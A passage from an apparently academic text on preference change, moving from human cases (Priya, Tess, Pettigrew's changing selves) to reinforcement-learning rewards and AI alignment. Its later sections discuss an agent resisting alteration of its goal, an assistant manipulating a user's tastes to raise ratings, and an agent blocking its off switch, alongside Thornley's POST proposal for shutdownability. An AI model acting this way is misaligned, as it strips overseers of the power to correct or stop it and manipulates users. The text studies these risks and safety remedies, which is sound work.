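Both methods show what Leo should do about the jobs once he loves the sea, but neither explains why he came to love it.

### Reasons that come and go

Dietrich and List try to explain where the initial change comes from. In their theory, an option has many properties, but only some of them, the salient ones, motivate a person at a given time. The person also has a fixed weighing, which ranks all possible combinations of properties. She ranks options by where their combinations of salient properties fall in this weighing.

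Priya is choosing between three degree courses. Medicine has a great professor but little mathematics. Physics has much mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. In Priya's weighing, the two properties together come first, then a great professor alone, then much mathematics alone, and last neither. Her ranking depends on what is salient to her:

| Salient properties | Ranking of the courses |
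|---|---|
| Great professor and much mathematics | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
| Great professor only | Medicine, then physics and biology equal |
| Much mathematics only | Physics, then medicine and biology equal |
| Neither | All three equal |

If Priya stops caring about who teaches her and starts caring about mathematics, her ranking of medicine and physics reverses, even though she hasn't learned anything new about either course. With this weighing, the theory also rules out her ever preferring biology to physics or medicine, whatever is salient.

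The weighing stays the same throughout, and this limits what the theory can explain. Suppose Priya disliked mathematics, so that her weighing ranked every combination that includes it below having neither property. When mathematics was salient, it would count against physics. When it wasn't, physics would have nothing in its favour. She could then never prefer physics to medicine. Yet people who hate mathematics sometimes come to love it, and it's hard to see what principle of rationality would forbid this. To describe such a conversion, we would have to let the weighing change, and Dietrich and List don't explain how it does.

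One could also question whether Priya's change is fundamental. The weighing looks very much like a preference ordering, and Dietrich and List later accepted that description. Her preferences between courses would then be derived from that ordering and whichever properties were salient to her. The theory would keep a single fixed ranking, but of combinations of reasons instead of courses. This proposal is more modest than Stigler and Becker's because it needs no hidden goods, but it needs an independent way to find out which properties are salient to a person. Without one, a theorist could always pick whichever row of the table matched Priya's latest choice.

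### When an experience is strong enough

The same experience can change one person's preferences but not another's. Priya and Daniel both prefer medicine to physics, by the same margin, and both enrol in medicine. In their first year they see a patient die. They already knew that patients die and roughly how seeing it would feel, so they learn nothing relevant about either subject. Daniel still switches to physics, while Priya stays in medicine.

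The commitment-based theory of preference change says that one person's preference changes more easily than another's because they hold it less firmly, which is different from holding a weaker preference. A fickle lover may want one person above all others on Monday and someone else on Wednesday. Conversely, almost everybody has a very weak preference for having $1,010 in the bank over $1,000, but it would take something like a religious conversion to reverse it.

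The theory assigns a number to each of a person's preferences, her commitment to it. An experience has two parts, a suggested preference and an intensity. Two rules then determine what happens:

1. Of all the consistent rankings that include the suggested preference, the candidate is the one that gives up the least commitment in total.
2. The person adopts the candidate only if the intensity of the experience is greater than that total.

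The patient's death pushes Daniel and Priya towards preferring physics to medicine, with an intensity of 7. This exceeds Daniel's commitment to preferring medicine, which is 6, so he switches to preferring physics. Priya's commitment is 8, so she still prefers medicine.

Because the rules add up commitments, other preferences can help keep a weakly held one in place. Suppose a third student also has a commitment of 6 to preferring medicine to physics, but ranks biology between them. He can't put physics above medicine without also reversing his preference for medicine over biology or for biology over physics. If his commitment to each of those two preferences is 2, the change would overturn commitments totalling at least 8, so he stays in medicine although Daniel left.

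As a standard of rationality, the theory fits the thought that trivial events shouldn't overturn important preferences. A student who reconsidered her degree after every minor annoyance would never finish it. But the theory requires a lot of measurement, and no one has measured an intensity of exactly 7. We must be able to compare intensity with commitment on one scale, and to compare each of them between people. Without comparisons between people, we could not say that Priya and Daniel had the same experience.

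Researchers could estimate an experience's intensity by how strongly pleasant or unpleasant it was, treating the two alike. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that every experience has a value on a single scale from good to bad, and researchers could ask people to report it. This is only a rough guide, since a toothache can be very unpleasant without changing anyone's career plans. A simpler version of the theory uses three levels, high, medium and low, so that a medium experience overturns commitments up to a medium level. This version needs less precise measurements but makes the same comparisons.

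Commitment is harder to measure. The obvious way to show that Priya's commitment exceeds 7 is to observe that an experience of intensity 7 didn't change her mind, but researchers can't then use her commitment to explain why she stayed. They would have to estimate it beforehand, perhaps from how she responded to earlier setbacks or how much her choice of career matters to her sense of who she is, and then predict which later experiences would change her mind.

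## Choosing when one's preferences will change

Someone who expects her preferences to change has to choose now on behalf of a later self who may disagree with her. Sometimes she can predict the day of the change, because it follows from how much less she values things further in the future.

### A preference that reverses on schedule

Suppose Tess can have either £50 on day 10 or £100 on day 12, and values a sum at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. On day 0, the £50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the £100 is worth 100/13, or about 7.7, so she plans to wait for the £100. On day 10, the £50 is worth 50, while the £100 is two days away and worth 100/3, or about 33.3, so she prefers the £50. Her preference switches after day 9, when she values the two payments equally.

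This is dynamic inconsistency, because Tess makes a plan that she later prefers to abandon, although she has learned nothing new. Her formula is a case of hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops steeply over the first few days of delay and then more and more slowly. A two-day wait that starts today cuts the value of £100 by two-thirds, but extending a ten-day wait by two days cuts it by only 15%.

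Under exponential discounting, by contrast, each day of delay multiplies value by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, the comparison comes out the same way on both days:

| | £50 on day 10 | £100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, seen from day 0 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Hyperbolic, seen from day 10 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Exponential, seen from day 0 | 17.4 | 28.2 |
| Exponential, seen from day 10 | 50 | 81 |

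The extra two days always multiply the value of the £100 by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the £100 is always worth 1.62 times as much as the £50. With a daily factor of 0.6, it would always be worth only 0.72 times as much, and the agent would plan from the start to take the £50. An exponential discounter can be very impatient, but she never reverses her ranking of the two payments.

Pettigrew (2018) proves in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that an agent must discount exponentially at a constant rate if her discounting depends only on the length of the delay, whatever today's date, and her comparison of two future dates never changes as they approach.

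In one sense, Tess's preferences are fixed. She always prefers £50 now to £100 in two days, and £100 in twelve days to £50 in ten. But a plan is about particular dates, and her ranking of payments on those dates changes as the dates get closer.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The economist Robert Strotz studied this problem in 1955, and theorists now distinguish three ways of dealing with it. A naive chooser makes the plan that looks best today and assumes she will follow it. If Tess is naive, she plans to wait for the £100 and then takes the £50. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will later prefer and picks the best plan she will carry out. McClennen's resolute chooser carries out her original plan even if her preferences change.

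Ulysses was sophisticated. He wanted to hear the Sirens sing but expected their song to make him steer for the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. If he had been naive, he would have sailed past untied and drowned, but a resolute Ulysses could have listened untied and still kept to his course.

A sophisticated chooser can gain a lot by binding herself. On day 0, Tess would commit herself to the later payment if she could, even if it fell from £100 to £60, because £60 on day 12 is worth 4.6 to her and £50 on day 10 is worth only 4.5. If she cannot bind herself, foresight doesn't help her much, because she knows she will take the £50 and can only plan around it.

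A resolute Tess gets the whole £100, but on day 10 she has to act against her preference. Some philosophers argue that this is rational because people who resist temptation do better by their own standards. Thoma replies that the argument fails if an agent's preferences set the standard for her choices, as its defenders assume. If preferences can be mistaken, as the self-torturer's may be, the argument is mostly unnecessary, because Tess can then have a straightforward reason to ignore a preference caused by temptation.

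It therefore matters whether someone who gives in has changed her preferences. Economists often treat temptation as a brief change of preference. Pettigrew objects that a person whose preferences had switched would feel no conflict, whereas tempted people feel pulled two ways. On his view, someone who reaches for another chocolate may still value her health more, but an urge interferes with the usual connection between her values and her actions. If Tess's wish for the £50 is such an urge, her ranking of the payments may never have reversed.

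### Paying for every change of mind

An agent whose preferences switch back and forth can lose money even if those preferences, unlike Rosa's, contain no cycle at any given time. Suppose Amir has a ticket for one of two musicals. Every morning he prefers the first musical, every afternoon he prefers the second, and he will pay £1 to exchange his ticket for the one he currently prefers. A dealer who visits twice a day can collect £10 from him in five days and leave him with the ticket he started with.

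Foresight would protect him from this dealer, as it protected Rosa from the recruiter's first scheme. But he might then pay to bind himself to his morning choice, and he would regret it by the afternoon.

Pettigrew uses a similar pair of theatre tickets to argue that a person can be open to exploitation without being irrational. He compares changing preferences with inconsistent beliefs. Someone who is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet, will accept bets that together lose money whatever Andi's height. Pettigrew says this does not by itself prove her irrational, because in some other situations her beliefs would serve her better than consistent ones. The stronger case against her is a mathematical result that, on a suitable average over all the bets she might face, some consistent set of beliefs would do better than hers however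 tall Andi is.

There is no such result for Amir, because averaging over bets requires one fixed set of values by which to judge the winnings, and Amir has two. If he had preferred the second musical all day, he would have saved his money. But if he had faced a single choice in the morning, with no later exchange, the same preference would have left him with a ticket that he actually liked less that morning.

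I find no obvious gap in this as a defence of changing one's mind.

If openness to exploitation were enough to make a person irrational, anyone who came to like a new kind of music would be irrational. This argument is a weaker defence of Amir, who could easily predict that he will lose £2 a day. His changes of taste may be costly without being irrational, but if he sees the pattern and keeps paying, he is planning badly.

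### Later selves and the Russian nobleman

People might discount the future as Tess does because they feel less connected to their more distant selves. Derek Parfit held that it is reasonable to care less about a future self who shares fewer of one's memories, beliefs and traits. As Pettigrew reports, Arif Ahmed objected that these connections do not fade at a constant rate. Many passing memories vanish within an hour, so a person is much less connected to her self an hour from now than to her self a minute from now. But a year and an hour from now, she will be connected to her present self almost as closely as a year and a minute from now, because only lasting memories and traits will remain by then. If she discounts the future according to these connections, her discounting is not exponential and her preferences can reverse. Ahmed concluded that such discounting can be irrational, because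 it leaves people open to exploitation. Pettigrew denies that being open to exploitation makes it irrational, for the reasons he gives about the tickets.

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit argued that weaker connections between a person's earlier and later selves also affect which commitments bind that person. In his best-known example, a young socialist Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the older man as someone else.

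Suppose that in middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit suggests that the wife may feel she made her promise to the young man, and that the older man cannot release her from it.

The nobleman binds himself like Ulysses, but Ulysses will be grateful for the rope once the ship has passed the island, whereas the older nobleman may hold his new views calmly for the rest of his life. It also matters why he changed his mind. If he had discovered that the peasants would immediately lose the land to moneylenders, his younger self might have wanted his wife to consent. If only his fundamental preferences have changed, there is no new fact that his younger and older selves would both accept as a reason.

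### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The nobleman at least knows what he might come to want. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some choices deny us even that. An experience is epistemically transformative if only living through it can teach you what it is like, and personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. Her main example, having a first child, is both. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

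1. To choose rationally by the standard model, you must assign a value to each possible outcome.
2. The value of being a parent depends largely on what it would be like for you.
3. You can't know what it would be like until you are a parent.
4. So you can't assign it a value, or work out whether having a child has the higher expected utility.

Even if you could, you would still have to decide whether to use the preferences you have now or the ones you would have as a parent. Paul's own solution is to ask instead whether you want to discover what being a parent is like and who you would become. Someone trying durian for the first time can likewise ask whether she wants to discover its taste, without knowing if she will like it.

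Critics have disputed steps 2 and 3. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson deny that outcomes matter mainly for how they feel. Many people want children for reasons they can assess beforehand, such as a partner's wishes. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa distinguish knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is. You can learn how good it is from other people's testimony or from similar experiences of your own. Paul answers that statistics about parents are too coarse to show how *you* would find parenthood, and that a choice based on them would not be authentically yours, because you would not have imagined yourself as a parent. But her own solution seems to fail this test, since you can want to discover what something is like without being able to imagine it.

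Mathony and Messerli looked for evidence that people are especially bad at predicting how they will feel after transformative experiences, but found that people mispredict their later happiness about as often for ordinary ones. If they are right, step 3 either poses no special problem for choices like parenthood or threatens ordinary choices too.

Reuter and Messerli show that one unknown value need not prevent a decision. Suppose a woman gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.4, her finances 0.35 and the experience of parenthood 0.25, and scores each option from 0 to 1 on all three. Having a child scores 1 on her partner's wishes and remaining childless scores 0, while both score 0.5 on her finances. Before the experience is counted, having a child totals 0.575 and remaining childless 0.175. The experience can add at most 0.25 to either total, so having a child scores higher whatever parenthood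 turns out to be like. Paul would reply that the experience might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else, so the woman cannot assume that its weight is small.

Pettigrew treats a person's future utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about. If she thinks parenthood has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −5, its expected value is 4, which she can compare with the value of remaining childless. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that such probabilities do not amount to knowledge if they rest only on statistics about other people. Pettigrew answers that a person can be justified in using probabilities that fall short of knowledge. Using probabilities addresses a person's uncertainty about her future utilities, but she still has to decide which of her selves' values to use.

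### A committee of selves

Pettigrew took up this question after struggling for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child. He had seen friends become parents and then value time with their children above time with their friends. He proposes that a person should choose as if on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She uses her current beliefs, because these already take account of anything useful in her earlier beliefs. But she takes a weighted average of all the selves' utilities, and picks the option that maximizes the expected value of this average.

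In his main example, Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now finds police work too regimented, but expects that years in the force would teach her to value conformity. Her utilities might be:

| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Aneri later, if she works in conservation | 3 | 5 |

Suppose she ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of *w*, and gives her later self the rest. The police job scores 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*), and the conservation job scores 5*w* + 5(1 − *w*), which is always 5. With equal weights, the police job wins by 6.5 to 5. If her present self gets a weight of 0.8, the conservation job wins by 5 to 4.4. The two jobs tie when *w* is 5/7, so her choice depends on whether *w* is above or below that value.

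The rule counts a later self's utilities only for the life that self would actually lead, so it leaves out the utility of 1 that Aneri would give to conservation work if she became a police officer. Aneri would be glad of her choice in either job, so she can't choose by asking which one she would be glad to have taken. Pettigrew makes the same point with two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then you eat the ice cream. You will wish you had the other dessert only on the first menu, yet the first is plainly the better meal.

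### Putting two selves on one scale

Aneri's sums are meaningful only if the 3 and the 10 are on the same scale. But each self's zero point and unit are arbitrary. We could subtract 6 from both of the police officer's numbers, giving 4 and −5, without changing that self's preferences. The police job would then score at most 4, and conservation would score higher whatever the weights. When Rosa added up her motives, subtracting 6 from every job's score for pay would have lowered every total equally, so the ranking would have stayed the same. In Aneri's case the zero point matters as well as the unit, because different options create different later selves.

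One way to compare the preferences of different selves is to assign 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. But then a man could raise the value of his lemon ice cream just by dreaming up worse nightmares. Harsanyi suggested asking which person you would rather be, and in what circumstances. Aneri could compare being her present self in one job with being her later self in the other, but if Paul is right, she can't imagine the later self well enough to do this.

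Another suggestion is to find something Aneri values equally at both times, such as eating chocolate ice cream. Pettigrew objects that utilities apply to whole outcomes, which all include a job and so change in value when her view of the job changes. He proposes comparing differences in value instead. The later Aneri might judge that a police officer's life with chocolate ice cream has gained as much value for her as the earlier difference in value between that life and the same life with vanilla. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the zero and the unit. They are easier for her than measuring the absolute strength of a desire, but her later self is better placed to make them than her present self, who has to choose first.

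### Whether past selves count

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Parfit had once wanted above all to be a poet, and the philosopher Richard Hare had wanted to drive trains when he was a small boy. Few people would think either man had a reason to change career once he no longer had the wish.

Pettigrew argues that the preferences of past selves may still count when those selves made sacrifices from which the present self benefits. In his first example, Roshni's grandmother put aside her own interests to educate Roshni, and hoped that she would go to university. After her grandmother's death, Roshni may reasonably let that hope tip a close decision. In a second example, Blandine gave up time with her friends for years to practise music and study, so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago, she lost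 interest in music and came to care most about physics. Her earlier efforts earned her a university place, so Pettigrew thinks that she too may give some weight to what her past selves wanted. He also argues that benefiting from certain sacrifices can even create an obligation to give those wishes weight.

Unlike the grandmother, who never gave up her hope, Blandine abandoned her own ambition. Pettigrew replies that if a person is a group of selves, Blandine's past selves never abandoned it either, because they still wanted to be musicians when they ceased to exist. Someone who thinks Blandine is one continuous person who changed her mind will not accept this, and can say that she was free to release herself from her own project.

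### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew largely lets the person choosing decide how much weight to give each of her selves. He thinks there are few rational limits on these weights, but he suggests considerations she may use, above all how closely a self is connected to her present one in memories, beliefs and values. For example, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows he will regret it once he retires. Because his retired self has such different values, he can give that self less weight and sign. If his retired self cared even more about the money, its values would be further from his present ones and he could give it still less weight, so an extreme later self can't determine the choice just by wanting something intensely.

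Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses the case. Fernanda would now like to spend the money on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. By the same reasoning she should commit it to the portraits, yet it seems at least as reasonable to favour her more generous later self. Similarly, if the Russian nobleman had been selfish when young and had tried to bind his generous older self, fewer people would want his wife to keep her promise.

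Burri notes that Pettigrew's rule could give extra weight to morally better values. She objects that this flexibility lets the rule accommodate almost any verdict, so it gives little guidance to someone who has not already decided. Brennan raised much the same problem about people with several utilities and no rule for combining them.

Even with the weights settled, the rule does not give a person one ranking for life. If Aneri always gives her present self the most weight, her weights shift as she ages. A few days into police training, she prefers a future with some independence at work. Years later she prefers one with less, and a dealer who knew this could charge her both times. She could prevent this by giving every self the same weight throughout her life. But then she would have to weigh the wishes of a self fifty years away, with whom she may share few memories or values, equally with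 her own, and Pettigrew thinks such decisions would hardly feel like hers.

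## Giving an artificial agent a single goal

The designer of an artificial agent has to give it a goal. In reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, designers usually express that goal as a single number. An agent built this way fits the economist's model more closely than any person does. Its designer still has to ask which goals a number can express and whether it is safe to run an agent that pursues only one goal.

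### One number per step

At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It learns which actions lead to the highest expected total reward, often giving later rewards less weight. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a hiker looking for a stream, whose reward might rise as she gets closer to the water. To make her look for good food instead, the designer would change only the reward.

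The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories.

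If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a utility function represents them, and the designer can set each step's reward equal to the utility that the step adds. The hypothesis then holds almost trivially. But the reward for a step may depend on the whole history before it, which no practical agent could remember. Most reinforcement learning therefore uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

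For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Take any two futures and put the same first step in front of both. The axiom requires that this step multiply the difference in value between the futures by a factor between 0 and 1, and that the factor be the same whichever two futures we picked. In symbols, where *t* is the step and *h* is what follows it,

*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

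Suppose a robot taxi waits at a red light. The wait has a reward of −1, and the value of the journey that follows is multiplied by 0.9. Two journeys worth 10 and 4 on their own are therefore worth 8 and 2.6 when the wait comes first, so the difference between them falls from 6 to 5.4. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented by a Markov reward of this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

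A shared first step can therefore shrink or remove the difference between two futures, but never reverse it. A diner who wants curry tonight only if she didn't eat it yesterday breaks this rule. An agent with Maya's gap between law and music would also violate the axioms, because completeness is one of the five.

### A task that no such reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple task for an agent that moves around a grid and knows only its current position. The agent may go left, right, up or down, but it must always move in the same direction. No reward that depends only on the agent's position and move ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others.

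A smaller version shows why. Suppose a taxi drives round a loop with two junctions. It can turn left or right at each, and either turn leads to the other junction. We want it to turn left at both or right at both, and we don't mind which. Let *L*₁ be the total reward it earns by turning left at the first junction, *R*₂ the total for turning right at the second, and so on. The two good policies earn *L*₁ + *L*₂ and *R*₁ + *R*₂, while the two bad ones earn *L*₁ + *R*₂ and *R*₁ + *L*₂. Each pair adds up to *L*₁ + *L*₂ + *R*₁ + *R*₂, so the good policies can't both earn more than the bad ones.

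The taxi could do the task if it remembered its first turn, because a reward could then depend on whether the second turn matched the first. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and co-workers later showed that adding information to the state in this way solves the problem. Theorists made the same kind of repair for Sen's dinner guest when they added "the last one" to the description of an apple. It has the same drawback here, because a designer who may add anything to the state can express any policy.

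Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under almost every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient method for finding a reward when one exists. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know where the agent will work before she can write down its goal.

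### Keeping the objectives apart

Bowling and colleagues imagine a robot taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university and must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A designer could score each objective and add up the scores with fixed weights, as Rosa did with her jobs. Multi-objective methods instead give the agent a reward for each objective and keep the totals separate.

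An agent that maximises a weighted sum will never choose some compromises. Suppose one route scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. Whatever the weights, either the first or the second route has a weighted average of at least 5, so the agent never chooses the third. A designer who keeps the scores separate can have the agent choose the route whose lower score is highest, which is the third. Tossing a coin between the first two routes would average 5 on both counts, but a passenger makes only one journey, and it will be either slow or uncomfortable.

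A weighted sum also cannot represent a firm limit. Suppose the taxi must be as fast as possible while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above:

| | Speed | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 6 | 0 |
| Route B | 8 | −1 |
| Route C | 0 | 1 |

The taxi prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But a coin toss between B and C averages a speed of 4 and a margin of 0, while a toss between A and C averages a speed of 3 and a margin of ½. Both tosses are within the limit, so the taxi prefers the faster one, which includes B. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that their theorem doesn't cover goals with such limits. Extra memory doesn't help, because the limit applies to an average over everything that might happen, not to any one journey.

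Memory can fix some failures that arise with goals involving risk. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 itself, and its designer cares enough about a predictable total that the agent should choose the opposite of what it received. It can't do so if its current state doesn't record the first number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies when a Markov reward can express goals with several objectives, goals that involve risk, and "modal" goals, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a designer might want a robot always to be able to return to its charger, even if it never does.

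A multi-objective method can produce a set of policies such that none is worse than another on every count, but a taxi can follow only one of them at a time, so someone still has to choose. Brennan raised the same problem about people with two utilities. The methods are useful because they let the designer see the alternatives before she sets the weights, and because they let her choose by a rule other than a weighted sum.

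### Why an agent might defend its goal

Suppose a designer finds that she has given an agent the wrong goal. She would like to replace it, but in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent would try to stop her. He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

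1. The agent judges every available action by its present utility function, which favours preserving books.
2. If the arsonist alters it, it will later burn books.
3. By its present utility function, that future is much worse than one in which it stays as it is.
4. So it will prevent the alteration if it can do so cheaply enough.

The argument needs fixed preferences at step 1, where the agent uses its present ranking to judge a future in which it would have a different one. It doesn't assume that the agent's preferences will stay the same, since there would then be no change to prevent. Pettigrew's rule for changing selves drops the step 1 assumption by also giving weight to the agent's later preferences. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of value if it remains a book lover. If the arsonist alters it, its present self would value the result at 2 and its later self at 14. An agent that gave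 its present self a weight of *w* would value the alteration at 2*w* + 14(1 − *w*), and would accept it if *w* were less than a third. Few designers would want an agent that agreed to become an arsonist, but the example shows that resistance to alteration follows from how the agent treats its future goals, and not from intelligence alone.

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler make a different objection to the argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They point out that instrumental reason requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals. This is convincing for an agent that simply changes its mind, but less so for one that can see the arsonist coming, because that agent still wants the books to survive and locking the door is a means to that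 end.

Even at that point the agent may have other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. His subject is power-seeking agents, but the same gap lies between steps 3 and 4 if the agent cares about its designer's wishes as well as about books. A single utility function can still include all of these concerns. The agent will then defend that function, but how hard it does so depends on how much weight the function gives the designer's wishes.

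### Standards for a role instead of preferences

So far we have assumed that the designer knows what she wants. In practice, developers often train an assistant to do what people prefer, so they must decide what counts as a preference and whose preferences to include. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual approach "preferentist". According to the paper, this approach assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should therefore aim to satisfy the preferences of one or more people.

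They reject each assumption. A preference for one option over another leaves out the reasons behind it, just as Ines and Mark's shared ranking at the homeless shelter left out theirs. A utility function requires that people can weigh all their values against one another, which Maya could not do. Rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and a theory on which they must does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

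Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards. For example, a good accountant looks for every lawful deduction but won't invent expenses, even if her client would like her to. An assistant that follows the standards of accountancy can do the same without weighing the client's tax savings against everyone else's interests. Different systems could have different standards, so nobody would have to combine all human values into one ranking.

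A defender of preferences can answer that the accountant also has preferences. Isaac's "extended" utility function had room for moral considerations, and a designer could likewise assign a very low utility to inventing an expense. This answers the objection that preferences are too narrow a form, at least when the standards rank every option consistently. But the designer still needs a basis for assigning that utility, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to settle by negotiation.

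Their alternative also has difficulties. Standards can conflict, as when an assistant's duty of confidentiality prevents it from warning somebody, and an agent with no rule for choosing between two conflicting standards has the same problem Dana had with her scores for pleasure and morality. Accountants have had centuries to develop their standards, but a general-purpose assistant has no comparable tradition. Negotiation also tends to favour people with more bargaining power. If we say that the standards are the ones people *would* agree to under fair conditions, we need some account of what those people would want, so we are relying on preferences again.

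### An assistant that changes its user

An assistant that tries to satisfy its user's preferences may also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) argues that most methods for training AI systems treat people's preferences as fixed, and can therefore reward a system for influencing its users in ways they don't want.

Suppose Owen asks an assistant to choose something for him to watch each evening for ten days. At first he gives a careful news report 5 points and a conspiracy video −3. But a single video would change his tastes, and he would then give each video 9. The assistant can show him ten reports, which leave his tastes as they are, or ten videos. The totals depend on which of Owen's preferences we use:

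| Whose judgement counts | Ten reports | Ten videos |
|---|---|---|
| Owen's tastes each evening | 50 | 78 |
| His original tastes throughout | 50 | −30 |
| His tastes at the end | 50 | 90 |

An assistant that learns to maximise Owen's evening ratings uses the first row. It accepts a rating of −3 on the first evening in return for nine later ratings of 9. Nobody has told it to manipulate him, and his later ratings are sincere. Judging the evenings by his final tastes makes the problem worse, because the assistant then gets credit for the first evening as well.

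Judging by Owen's original tastes gives the answer most people would want here, but it would also rule out changes for the better. If he disliked exercise and asked for a personal trainer, he might come to love running, and an assistant that served his original tastes would see no value in this. We could instead let the assistant influence him only if the change is an improvement by both his old tastes and his new ones. This keeps it from showing him the videos, but also from helping with any change that he now regards as a loss.

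Carroll and colleagues also consider limiting how far ahead the assistant plans. If it maximized only tonight's rating, it would show Owen a report, which he would rate 5, rather than the first video, which he would rate −3. But this works only because he dislikes the first video. If he enjoyed it slightly more than a report, the same assistant would show it to him and change his tastes without planning to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it means to serve a user whose preferences change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

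Pettigrew could largely let Aneri decide how much weight to give each of her selves, because she was choosing her own future. But Owen isn't making the choice that changes him, and may not know that anyone is making it. He could tell the assistant in advance which changes he would welcome, which amounts to giving it one of Sen's meta-rankings. That would settle the clear cases, though the videos might change his meta-ranking too.

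### No preference about when to stop

When an agent has the wrong goal, its designer may want at least to switch it off. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published a theorem suggesting that this is hard to guarantee. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) explains the basic idea with an agent that has complete preferences and regards a short life and a long one as exactly equal. Any improvement to the long life makes the agent prefer it, so it may resist shutdown, while any improvement to the short life makes it seek shutdown. The agent is therefore safe only when the two lives are exactly tied, which is rare.

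Incomplete preferences offer a solution, because an agent can still lack a preference between two options after an improvement to one of them that would have broken a tie. Thornley proposes to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. He calls this condition POST. He says an agent lacks a preference between two options if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. Maya would form a preference between law and music if the salary rose far enough, but a POST-agent would still lack a preference between trajectories of different lengths however much one of them improved.

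In a world full of uncertainty, an agent seldom chooses a definite length. Its actions only make early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule for these cases, called Neutrality+. The agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions affect the probability of each length. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can leave its off switch alone or block it:

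| | Earnings if it shuts down early | Earnings if it runs on | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| Block the switch | 3 | 9 | 10% |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser blocks the switch, because it expects to earn 8.4 if it does and only 7 if it doesn't. A neutral agent adds up the earnings for the two lengths. It gets 14 for leaving the switch alone and 12 for blocking it, so it leaves the switch alone. The proposal's main attraction is that it could work even if the designer had got the rest of the agent's goal wrong. The agent would make the same choice if the numbers stood for paperclips that nobody wanted. Thornley presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents that always do what people want or that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

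The argument requires that blocking the switch reduce the agent's sum. If it didn't, both sums would be 14 and the agent might or might not block the switch.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, as Thornley notes, that designers could use the same device in any other case where an agent should have preferences within each of several contexts but none between them.

### Training for indifference

To train an agent to vary the length of its life, Thornley and his co-workers reduce its reward when it repeats a length. In each round, it moves around a small grid and collects coins before time runs out, and it can press a button that gives it more time. Its reward for a coin depends on two things. One is the coin's value as a share of all that the agent could have collected in a life of the length it chose, so longer lives are not worth more. The other is a multiplier,

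λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*),

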